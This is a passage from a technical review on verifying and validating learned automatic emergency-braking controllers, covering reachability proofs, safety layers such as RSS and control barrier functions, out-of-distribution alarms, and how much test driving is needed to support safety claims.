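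Unlike the brake of Tran and colleagues, the repaired controllers have a safety proof with no time limit. The analysis can stop once the reachable set at one step lies inside the set at the step before, because later steps cannot add new states. The proof still depends on the model, in which the vehicle ahead never brakes.

In another test, with a simple model of a steered car, the original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO took 42 seconds to remove it, changing 39 cells. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the violation was a rare but real failure or a false alarm caused by over-approximation. This uncertainty is the main difficulty with such proofs, and it would matter in emergency braking because a repair made in response to a false alarm could make the car brake unnecessarily.

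### Larger networks and camera images

Controllers that receive a few numbers, such as distance and speed, usually have only a few layers and are relatively easy to verify, according to *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026). Verification still gets harder as the network grows. Tran and colleagues also analysed four controllers for following another car, with 60 to 200 neurons, over 5 seconds. They proved the 100-neuron controller safe for all ten ranges of starting positions, in five to six minutes each. They proved the 200-neuron controller safe for only five, and each range took 29 to 64 minutes. Random simulations found no violations in the other five, so the failed proofs may have been false alarms.

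Verification tools can now check a single decision by a much larger network, but a feedback loop is harder to verify because errors build up from step to step. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports tests on robotic systems with up to 72 dimensions, using parallel computation and networks trained to be easier to verify. Chae and colleagues' network may therefore be small enough for current tools, but a proof would still need an assumption about what the pedestrian does.

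A camera adds thousands of inputs, and no equation gives the image it will record at a particular distance from an obstacle. Researchers replace the camera with another neural network that generates an image from the car's state, and analyse both networks together. Earlier studies used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which vary their images with random numbers. These numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which range corresponds to, for example, normal changes in daylight. If the range is too wide, the analysis includes images that no camera would produce.

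In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the random numbers, so that each state gives exactly one image. In four tests, including a simulated braking system in CARLA, this produced tighter results than a GAN. Their braking requirement covered both kinds of error to some extent, since the car had to avoid a collision and stop within a set distance of the vehicle ahead. But because each state gives only one image, the proof does not cover changes in light or weather.

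Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, restored this variation by replacing the random numbers with physical quantities such as lighting. Developers can then specify the range of conditions that a proof covers. They also combined several kinds of analysis, including one that works backwards from the unsafe states. On an emergency braking problem with greyscale images from a GAN, they resolved every part of the state space, either proving it safe or finding a collision, whereas the best earlier method had left 38 per cent unresolved. With colour images from their new model, they resolved over 80 per cent.

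These results hold only as far as the generated images match what a real camera would record. Akinwande and colleagues trained their image model on simulated images, so an error in the simulator would carry over into the proof. Engineers can now verify small braking controllers that use a few measured quantities and, in some cases, controllers that use simple simulated images. To verify a controller that uses a real camera in ordinary traffic, they would first need evidence that the image model covers the rain, glare and unfamiliar objects in the controller's operational design domain.

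## Can a separate safety layer make a learned controller safe?

Engineers can put a simpler component between a trained network and the brakes instead of proving that the network always brakes in time. This *safety layer*, or shield, checks each action the network proposes against a rule. It passes allowed actions to the brakes and replaces any other with one that the rule allows. In *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework* (2022), for example, a car learns to cross an unprotected intersection, and a rule-based safety controller takes over whenever the learned controller breaks the safety constraint.

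With a separate safety layer, nobody has to analyse the network. A proof about the layer holds whatever the policy proposes, as long as the layer steps in while some action can still prevent the collision. An offline proof about the network covers only one set of weights, so developers have to repeat it after retraining.

### Limiting the average cost in training

*Constrained reinforcement learning* puts safety into the training instead. The designers give each step a cost c, separate from the reward, and look for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

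E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ while the average cost is above the limit d and lowering it when the cost is below. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) uses a deep Q-network of this type as a baseline. One advantage of the method over a fixed collision penalty is that it sets the tolerated risk explicitly through d, which people can read and dispute. In the reward function of Chae and colleagues, the tolerated risk was a by-product of the constants.

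The limit still applies only to an average. If a collision has a cost of 1 and d is 0.001, a policy that hits one pedestrian in every thousand emergencies meets the limit exactly. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses a cost that combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm. This makes the average more meaningful, but if the cost multiplies the two, a 1 per cent chance of a minor injury counts the same as a 0.01 per cent chance of an injury a hundred times worse.

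*Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of safety claim. At the lowest level, training encourages the controller to keep expected cost within a limit. At the middle level, the controller respects its constraints with a stated probability, and at the highest it respects them at every step. Most reinforcement learning methods reach only the lowest level. Safety layers aim for the highest, usually using a model of how the vehicle moves.

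### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known rule of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). No car can rule out every accident, because another car can always drive into it, so RSS aims to ensure that the car never *causes* one. It turns common driving sense into formulas for safe distances ahead and to the side, for right of way, and for caution where something may be hidden, such as a child behind a parked car.

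For a car at speed v_r behind another at speed v_f, the minimum safe distance is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or zero if this is negative. The formula assumes that the front car brakes at up to b_max. The rear car needs a response time ρ, during which it may still accelerate at a, and then brakes at b_min or more.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 10.4 m while responding and 57.8 m while braking. The front car covers 25 m before it stops, so the safe distance is about 43 m.

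Once the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must make the "proper response" by starting to brake at 4 m/s² or more within half a second. If both cars keep to their limits, they can't collide. As a safety layer, RSS leaves the policy unrestricted while the gap is safe and imposes the proper response when it isn't.

The safe distance depends heavily on the parameters, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set. If the rear car is assumed to brake at 8 m/s², the distance falls from 43 m to 14 m. With the original values, a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 50 km/h would have to respond from 37 m away, although full braking at 8 m/s² would stop it in 12 m. Responding this early suits an automated car that controls its speed all the time, but an emergency brake that is supposed to leave the driver alone until the last moment would constantly intervene unnecessarily.

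Hassanin and colleagues, in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, compared the original RSS with a modified version in two car-following controllers. The modified version allowed higher speeds and smaller gaps. In most of the safety-critical events from human driving, it also raised the average minimum time to collision, from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds with one controller and from 1.53 to 3.44 seconds with the other. Some of the original version's caution therefore seems unnecessary, at least in car following.

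### Control barrier functions

RSS switches from complete freedom to a prescribed response. A *control barrier function* can tighten the limits gradually. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. In every safe state, the controller must have at least one action that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −κh

where κ is a positive constant. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of h in place of κh.) Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all, so a car that starts in the safe set and always obeys the inequality never leaves it. The layer selects the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed.

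For a stationary obstacle at distance d, we can use the spare distance h = d − v²/(2b), where b is the strongest braking available. If the car brakes at u, the inequality becomes

u ≥ b(1 − κh/v)

In the first section's example, the car is 20 m from the obstacle at 50 km/h with b = 8 m/s², so h is 7.9 m. With κ = 1 per second, the car must brake at 3.4 m/s² or more. The layer raises a proposed 2 m/s² to 3.4 m/s² but leaves a proposed 5 m/s² unchanged. With κ = 2 per second, the layer requires no braking until the car is 19 m away. As κ increases, the layer acts more like an ordinary emergency brake that does nothing until 12 m and then brakes fully.

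The guarantee assumes that b, d and v are correct. On a slippery road that allows only 4 m/s², the same car needs 24 m to stop. The car is already outside the true safe set, but the layer still calculates a margin of almost 8 m. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) points out that such safety filters generally assume the state is known perfectly or estimated with known accuracy.

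### Monitors proved correct in advance

A safety layer can also check its assumptions while the car is driving. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) starts with a written controller that leaves some choices open, and a computer-checked proof that every permitted sequence of choices is safe. The learning system then looks for the best sequence.

Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a car at position x that must not pass a stop sign at m. It may always brake, at b, but it may accelerate at A only if

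2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

where ε is the longest time between two decisions. At 50 km/h, with b = 8 m/s², A = 3 m/s² and ε = 0.1 seconds, the car needs at least 14 m to be allowed to accelerate. The RSS formula gives the same distance for a stationary car ahead if the response time is 0.1 seconds and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s². Both add the distance covered before braking starts to the stopping distance.

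A theorem prover then turns the model into two checks. The *controller monitor* tests whether the proof permits a proposed action. The *model monitor* compares the vehicle's latest movement with what the equations predicted. As long as the model is accurate, the system never enters an unsafe state, even during training.

If the model monitor finds a mismatch, the algorithm lets the learning system take any action, because the proof no longer shows which actions are safe. An emergency brake should not have fewer restrictions at that moment, though this may make sense for a system exploring an unfamiliar environment. The monitor may also detect the mismatch too late. On a slippery road, it does so when a braking command of 8 m/s² reduces the car's speed by only 0.4 m/s in a tenth of a second instead of 0.8 m/s. By then, the car may be 14 m from an obstacle and need 24 m to stop.

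Engineers can include such errors in the proof if they know the maximum size. In *Safe AI for CPS* (2018), Fulton and Platzer model a car that must stop before a fixed obstacle although its acceleration may differ from the command by up to δ. The required distance becomes v²/(2(b − δ)). With b = 8 and δ = 4 m/s², this is 24 m at 50 km/h, which is enough for the slippery road but makes the car brake twice as far from the obstacle as necessary on a dry one. They argue that engineers can't ignore even a disturbance with a 5 per cent probability, because it might still happen during a long drive.

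The 2018 experiment with these monitors simulated a car that follows another and can brake, accelerate or hold its relative speed. The controllers used a table of values instead of a neural network. After 100,000 training steps, Fulton and Platzer tested each controller from every starting state in which a crash was avoidable.

| Controller | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
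| Q-learning alone | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Q-learning with monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |

The monitors prevented every crash, but with them the controller braked too often and lost the other car from 96 per cent of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that their method led to significantly fewer such cases, but their table shows more than five times as many. Without monitors, the controller crashed from 82 per cent of the starting states, so it had learned very little and almost all the safety came from the monitors.

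They then broke the model's assumptions by sometimes shifting the cars' relative position by two units. With a 5 per cent chance of a shift, between 3 and 7 starting states led to a crash under the monitored controller, depending on how long it had trained. With a 50 per cent chance, 41 did. The guarantee no longer held, but performance declined gradually as shifts became more likely.

### Safety layers in deep reinforcement learning

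Several groups have combined RSS with deep reinforcement learning. *Reliable safety decision-making for autonomous vehicles* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds RSS into a method called safety assurance reinforcement learning (SARL), because it is hard to ensure safety across varied scenarios with reinforcement learning alone. *Safe and Rule-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving at Intersections* (Zhang, Kacem and colleagues) adds an RSS-based checker to a policy for intersections. *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Huang and Lv, 2024) uses RSS as a "safety mask" in both training and testing, and reports drastically fewer collisions in simulations and experiments.

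A collision rate alone doesn't show whether a safety layer also stops the controller from completing manoeuvres. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026) added a layer to policies for joining a line of connected vehicles. The layer allowed a lane change only if the TTC to the vehicles concerned was at least 2 seconds, and a speed adjustment only if it was at least 1 second. Collision rates, which had been relatively high in dense traffic, fell to 0.1 per cent or less, but the manoeuvres that had ended in collisions were now abandoned. A car can retry an abandoned lane change later, but an emergency braking system can't put off braking when a pedestrian is in front of the car.

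A safety layer with a poorly chosen rule still allows collisions. Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, trained a deep Q-network to drive on a simulated three-lane motorway. If an action would leave too small a gap, a safety layer made the car brake, brake hard or hold its speed, depending on the time to collision. The car still collided in some of the 3,000 test runs, and more often in denser traffic. Collisions fell significantly after the group added a network that predicted the next few states and penalised actions expected to break the gap rule.

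Baheri and colleagues conclude that rules such as RSS are insufficient when other drivers behave unexpectedly. But the rule in their experiment used only the current gap and relative speed. If two cars are travelling at the same speed, it requires only a fixed minimum gap, whereas RSS also allows for the front car braking suddenly. The experiment is therefore good evidence against simple TTC rules but weak evidence against RSS.

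A safety layer that allows for the worst case has to intervene more. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calculated shields that prevent a collision whatever the other car does, even when information about that car arrives late. As the delay grew in half-second steps, the shield intervened earlier and for longer, although the worst case often did not occur.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a limit on the performance lost in this way:

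|V_shield − V| ≤ ηΔ/(1 − γ)

V is the expected discounted return without the layer, and V_shield is the return with it. The layer intervenes with probability at most η, and Δ is the largest change one intervention can make to the reward for that step. If η = 0.01, Δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 1 point. But if a single step can reduce the reward by 100 points, as a collision does in Chae and colleagues' reward function, the limit is 100 points, which is too high to be of much use. The derivation also assumes that the rewards with and without the layer differ only at steps where it intervenes, but in braking, one intervention changes the speed and distance at every later step.

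The layer can also affect training, because a policy that never experiences the results of its bad actions gets little feedback that would discourage them. Baheri and colleagues penalised every action that the layer rejected. When Fulton, Hunt and colleagues tried such a penalty in a video game, overall performance fell and the policy did not learn to avoid unsafe states. Developers should therefore also test the policy in simulation without the layer, to find out how much the policy depends on it.

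### Alarms for unfamiliar situations

*Out-of-distribution detection* checks for situations unlike those in a policy's training, which distance rules don't do. It scores how unusual the inputs are and hands control to a fallback when the score passes a threshold. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), this matters in open environments because developers can't anticipate every event.

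Haider and colleagues tested how much such alarms improve safety, using a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it. The trained policy succeeded in 99 of 100 ordinary runs. They then changed the task in five ways and counted a run as dangerous if the box fell to the floor or dropped more than 10 cm onto the table. The fallback was to stop moving the arm. They replayed each dangerous run, stopping the arm earlier each time, until they found the last moment at which stopping would have prevented the fall.

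| Change | Dangerous runs out of 100 | Preventable by stopping | Detected in time by the three detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 52 | 51 | 83–98% |
| Heavier box | 30 | 30 | 10–43% |
| Sphere instead of box | 36 | 32 | 58–81% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 67–92% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 18–32% |

The detectors scored well on the usual measure. Given one step from an ordinary run and one from a changed run, they rated the changed step as more unusual about 90 per cent of the time. But on average they raised the alarm in time in only 52 to 65 per cent of dangerous cases, and they raised false alarms in 81 to 85 per cent of the cases that needed no intervention, because they detected unfamiliar situations and many of those were harmless.

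A detector that compared single states with the training data caught only 10 per cent of the dangerous heavy-box runs in time, because the box looked normal until the arm lifted it. A detector that predicted the next state and measured its prediction error caught 43 per cent. A pedestrian who turns back halfway across the road would pose a similar problem for an emergency brake, because the sequence of positions is new even though each position is ordinary. The robot's failure rates don't apply to cars, but detectors in cars face the same conflict between early and accurate alarms.

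False alarms are especially serious in braking. Haider and colleagues set their threshold to flag 1 per cent of ordinary steps as unusual. At ten decisions a second, that rate would produce 360 false alarms an hour. If each triggered full braking, the car would be undrivable. Frequent false alarms can also teach operators to ignore alarms, as *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns.

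*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* links the alarm more closely to safety. It first determines how large an error in the estimated state the controller can tolerate, then calibrates the detector to trigger the fallback when the error exceeds that limit. The resulting guarantee holds with high probability, provided a safe fallback exists.

### When the controller is itself the emergency brake

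Most driving systems can fall back on braking, but automatic emergency braking (AEB) is usually already the last layer, which corrects the mistakes of a driver or an automated driving system. A safety layer for a learned emergency brake is in effect a second emergency brake, and designers have to decide what happens when the two disagree.

Suppose the learned brake and the written rule each miss 2 per cent of emergencies and brake falsely once in 1,000 hours, and their errors are independent. If the car brakes whenever either one triggers, it misses only 0.04 per cent of emergencies but brakes falsely about twice in 1,000 hours. If it brakes only when both trigger, false activations almost disappear, but it misses about 4 per cent of emergencies. In practice, both often rely on the same sensors, so many of their errors coincide, as when the camera doesn't detect a pedestrian and neither one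 brakes.

Unnecessary braking can cause a crash. Suppose two cars are travelling at 90 km/h with a gap of 16 m, as in the tests of Chen and colleagues (2024). The front car brakes at 8 m/s² for no reason, and the driver behind takes one second to react before braking just as hard. The rear car hits the front one at a closing speed of 29 km/h. Under RSS with the parameters above, the driver behind is responsible, because the safe distance would have been about 62 m. Even if that is a fair way to assign blame, a hazard analysis has to count the crash because the learned controller triggered it.

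Braking can also be the wrong manoeuvre. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates critical test scenarios, notes that a car may still avoid a collision by steering and braking together when braking alone is too late.

If designers let the rule override the policy whenever full braking becomes necessary, the claim that the car brakes in time depends entirely on the rule. A policy that never braked would have the same guarantee. The learned policy can brake earlier and more gently, so that the rule seldom has to intervene, and it can account for factors the rule omits, such as the vehicle behind. Wang and colleagues used a similar division in their three-vehicle controller, where the policy acts only if its predicted harm is no greater than the formula's. But the safety layer's proof does not cover the policy's added benefits, so developers need separate evidence for them.

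Supporters of this design can reply that this is its strength. Haider and colleagues cite earlier researchers who claim that only the recovery system needs certification, not the machine learning. This is reasonable for missed braking if engineers have validated the rule well, including its assumptions about friction, brake delay and sensor errors. The rule is small enough to analyse, and developers can improve the policy without weakening the rule.

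The argument doesn't extend to false activation, because a rule that can only add braking can't stop the policy from braking on an empty road. The layer therefore also needs to limit the policy's braking, for example to 3 m/s² unless the rule also detects a collision threat. In the example with two cars at 90 km/h, a false activation at 3 m/s² would cause no crash, since the gap would shrink by only about 2.4 m before the rear car was slower than the front one. But the limit would also prevent the policy from braking hard for a danger that the rule had missed, so designers have to decide how much extra protection to give up for fewer dangerous false activations.

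## How much driving without a crash would show that a system is safe?

After adding a safety layer, developers still don't know how often the whole system will miss an emergency or brake falsely. The direct way to find out is to run the system many times and count the failures. A system that never fails in the test may still fail later, but the number of successful runs sets an upper limit on how likely that is.

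### The bound for zero failures

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p in every trial, and the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95 per cent bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. "95 per cent confidence" here means that any system with a failure probability above the bound would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. It does not mean that this system's failure probability has a 95 per cent chance of being below the bound, because that claim would also need an estimate from before the test.

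Chae and colleagues' braking system had no collisions in 10,000 simulated crossings at each tested time to collision (TTC) of 1.5 seconds or more. This puts the upper bound on the collision rate at each of these TTCs at about 3 in 10,000 encounters. There were 13 such TTCs, so if they are weighted equally, the combined 130,000 trials lower the bound to about 2.3 in 100,000.

This bound applies only to encounters that the same simulator generates with the same settings. It does not cover wet roads, cameras that lose sight of people, or pedestrians who turn back or step out when the car is closer. A million more simulated trials would tighten the bound but would not include any of these cases.

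### The distance needed to match human drivers

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, applied this bound to fully automated vehicles. They treated each mile as a trial and each death as a failure. US traffic had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

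The system would have to drive 442 million km without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A vehicle exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5 per cent chance of covering it without a death.

Other claims require the test to include some deaths. To estimate a death rate to within 20 per cent, the fleet must have (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human rate, this takes 8.8 billion miles. The distance needed to show that a vehicle is safer than human drivers is

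n = λ((1.645 + z)/(λ_h − λ))²

Here λ_h is the human death rate, λ is the vehicle's true rate, and z depends on the desired chance of detecting the difference. If the vehicle is 20 per cent safer, the test needs 5 billion miles for a 50 per cent chance of detection (z = 0) and 11 billion for an 80 per cent chance (z = 0.842). If the vehicle is only 5 per cent safer, an 80 per cent chance requires 215 billion miles.

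| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| No worse than human drivers, with no such event in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate estimated to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than human drivers, if truly 20% better (80% chance of detection) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

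The human benchmark is uncertain. The death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and the true crash rate may be about twice the reported one. The blog Driverless Future argues that a test should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, because one crash can kill several people. With its figures of 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes, the required distance rises by about 9 per cent, to 300 million miles.

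Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes that validation takes billions of miles. He estimates from an epidemiological analysis that fleets would need only millions of miles in California, the US as a whole and China, but 1.9 billion in Sweden, where fatal crashes are already rare. The zero-failure bound does not support a figure of just a few million, because ten million miles without a death show only that the rate is below about 30 per 100 million miles, 27 times the human rate. An estimate in the millions therefore needs a different criterion or further assumptions.

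### Test distance for false activations

False activation is easier to test because a higher rate is tolerable and every kilometre of ordinary driving gives the system a chance to brake wrongly. *Aspects to consider while defining acceptance criteria and validation target* (2022) separates the acceptance criterion, which sets the tolerable risk, from the validation target, which is the amount of testing needed to show that the system meets it. An early version of the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (ISO, 2019) included a worked example for false alarms in automatic emergency braking (AEB).

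Suppose, for illustration, that the criterion is at most one false activation in 100,000 km. At that rate, a driver who covers 15,000 km a year would experience one about every seven years. The bound requires 3 × 100,000 = 300,000 km without a false activation, which 20 test cars could drive in 30 days at 500 km a day each. They would need 300 days for a criterion of one in a million kilometres.

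A system that only just meets the criterion would pass this test 5 per cent of the time. One with a third of the permitted rate would pass 37 per cent of the time, and one with a tenth of it 74 per cent. Developers can make the result depend less on chance by planning a longer test that allows some failures. Allowing one false activation, for example, requires about 470,000 km.

Someone also has to judge whether each activation was false. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been unnecessary or it may have prevented a crash. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, recommend using the data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. This reconstruction depends on a model of how other road users would have moved. If engineers instead record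 the controller's commands without sending them to the brakes, they can often see what happened without automatic braking, unless the driver reacted.

### Missed braking needs a count of emergencies

The same 300,000 km would provide almost no evidence about how often the system fails to brake when it should. Suppose, again for illustration, that emergency braking is needed once every 100,000 km. The test would then include about three emergencies. Even if the system brakes correctly in all three, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its probability of missing one is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63 per cent.

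To show that automatic emergency braking (AEB) misses fewer than 1 per cent of emergencies, developers need about 300 emergencies without a miss. At one emergency per 100,000 km, that would take 30 million km of driving. A million kilometres on an empty motorway might not test the response to any obstacle. In ordinary traffic, an attentive driver also tends to brake before AEB has to, so many emergencies never test it fully. Developers therefore need to count dangerous encounters and create most of them on a track or in simulation. To estimate the risk on the road, they can then multiply the probability of a miss by the number of emergencies per kilometre. In this example, the risk is at most one missed emergency in 10 million km.

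### What breaks the calculation

A software update changes the system under test, so the old network's successes count as evidence about the retrained one only if there is reason to think the new one is no worse. Otherwise, the count restarts at zero. A developer who updates the braking software every month and drives 100,000 km between updates would then never complete the 300,000 km test.

Trials are often not independent either. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, note that a sudden change in driving conditions can cause an automated vehicle to make a series of mistakes, and that the inputs that make software fail tend to be close together. A brake that decides ten times a second does not complete 36,000 independent trials in an hour. Suppose 10,000 simulated runs consist of 100 situations with 100 slight variations each, and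 the brake handles either all the variations of a situation or none of them. The runs then amount to only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent.

The test routes may also differ from the roads where people use the car. Suppose a brake activates falsely once every million kilometres on motorways and once every 50,000 km in towns. On test routes that are 90 per cent motorway, it averages one false activation every 345,000 km or so, well within the criterion above. For an owner who does 90 per cent of their driving in town, it averages one about every 55,000 km, which fails the criterion.

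### Adding evidence from before the test

The zero-failure bound is calculated without using what engineers knew before the test. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge in a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and then updates it with the test results. But when a test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify every detail of it.

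*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for less. In the version of Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a minimum rate that no vehicle can improve on. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable result. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below a limit p is then at least

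θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95 per cent gives n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ]/(p − ε). Zhao and colleagues take the human death rate as p and a rate 100 times lower as ε. The vehicle then needs 69 million miles without a death if prior confidence is 90 per cent, which is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, and 476 million if it is 10 per cent. The two methods give the same figure when prior confidence is about 50 per cent, and at 95 per cent the formula requires no driving.

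*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that the method could make road testing feasible where confidence is already fairly high. That confidence is hard to justify. In this example, the assessor must be 90 per cent sure, before any road test, that the vehicle will cause no more than one death in 9 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues would base such confidence on simulation, on experience with similar systems, and on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify without machine learning. A hand-written safety layer might justify such confidence about missed braking, but there is little experience with systems comparable to a learned brake on its own.

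The method is more practical for smaller claims. Suppose an assessor is already 90 per cent confident that a brake misses no more than 0.1 per cent of emergencies. To be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent, they need 83 emergencies without a miss instead of 299.

By the same formula, with 90 per cent prior confidence and a minimum rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, a single death raises the total distance required from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles. Under what is now the least favourable prior, a vehicle that meets the goal almost never causes a death, so even one death is strong evidence that this vehicle does not meet it.

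An update can also require a lot more driving. If a vehicle has driven 69 million miles without a death and the assessor is 99 per cent sure that a new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure, it needs 170 million, more than the original did. The same figures apply if the vehicle moves to a new city that is probably no more dangerous than the old one.

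Salako and Zhao extended the method to trials that may not be independent. They found that a long run without failures can eventually lower an assessor's confidence, because an unreliable system whose failures come in clusters can also produce such a run. They consider the testing futile unless the assessor's prior confidence is high enough.

The records must also distinguish between the two kinds of error, false interventions and missed ones. Salako and Muhammad applied the method to a monitor that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. In one example, the monitor makes its first error after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who accounts for the two kinds of error separately then needs to see about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95 per cent confidence. If the record shows only that some error occurred, the calculated number is about a thousandth of that,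 which is dangerously optimistic.

### Weighting failures by how the system is used

A test can also allow for differences between the test situations and those on the road. Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2022), estimate the probability that a learned classifier gets a random input wrong. They weight the inputs by an *operational profile*, which describes how often each kind occurs in use, and include evidence of whether small changes to an input alter the answer. In its simplest form, the calculation is

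P(failure) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where w is the share of situations of each kind and p is the probability of failure in that kind.

Suppose that 90 per cent of the crossings encountered by Chae and colleagues' braking system start at a TTC of 1.5 seconds or more, 7 per cent at 1.3 seconds, 2 per cent at 1.1 and 1 per cent at 0.9. At the collision rates from their trials, the overall rate would be about 1.04 per cent, more than 30 times the bound for the easier crossings. More than half of the collisions would come from the rarest group. If that group made up 2 per cent of crossings and the easiest 89 per cent, the overall rate would rise to 1.65 per cent. Developers therefore need accurate data on how often rarely observed situations occur.

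Dong and colleagues' model covers classifiers, which process one input at a time, so the calculation for automatic emergency braking has to use whole encounters, as in this example. The calculation still needs a failure probability for each kind of encounter, including those too dangerous to test with real pedestrians.

### Counting less severe events

Crashes are much more common than deaths, so a test can measure the crash rate over a shorter distance. Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes for this reason in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a mailing-list reply about the RAND report. He argued that seat belts and airbags already keep many crashes from becoming fatal, and that driverless cars will still have them. He read from the RAND graph that the test would need about 1 million miles, which 100 cars could cover in a year at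 10,000 miles each.

Crash rates are a reliable guide to death rates only if the share of crashes that kill someone stays roughly the same. US traffic has about one death for every 174 reported crashes, based on figures in the RAND report. If an automated vehicle had half the crash rate of human drivers but three times as many deaths per crash, its death rate would be 50 per cent higher than theirs, although its crash rate would make it look safer.

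Bishop gives no data on whether the ratio would hold. In Wang and colleagues' three-vehicle simulations, one learned policy collided less often than the formula but caused more harm on average, so fewer crashes do not always mean less harm. Kalra and Paddock cite a comparison in which Google's early test fleet seemed to have fewer crashes that damaged only property, but had driven too little to support any conclusion about injuries or deaths.

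Disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from an automated system, provide even more data. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims. The number of disengagements can fall because the software has improved, but also because the routes have become easier or the drivers trust the system more.

For an emergency brake, engineers could record how far from the obstacle the car stops. If it usually stops 5 m away, a few stops at 3.5 m could show, before any collision, that it sometimes brakes late. But if the camera fails to detect a pedestrian at all, the car may hit them without braking, even if every earlier stop left a comfortable margin.

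## How are rare dangerous situations found and measured in simulation?

A simulator can put a braking controller through more emergencies in a day than a test fleet meets in years. Developers use it for two tasks. *Falsification* means finding at least one situation in which the controller fails, so that they can study and repair the fault. *Rate estimation* means working out how often failures will happen in use. Falsification doesn't show how often a failure will happen, because a collision it finds might occur once in a thousand encounters or once in a billion. A search that finds nothing is not evidence of a low rate either, because falsification usually covers only a limited part of the possible failures, according to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026).

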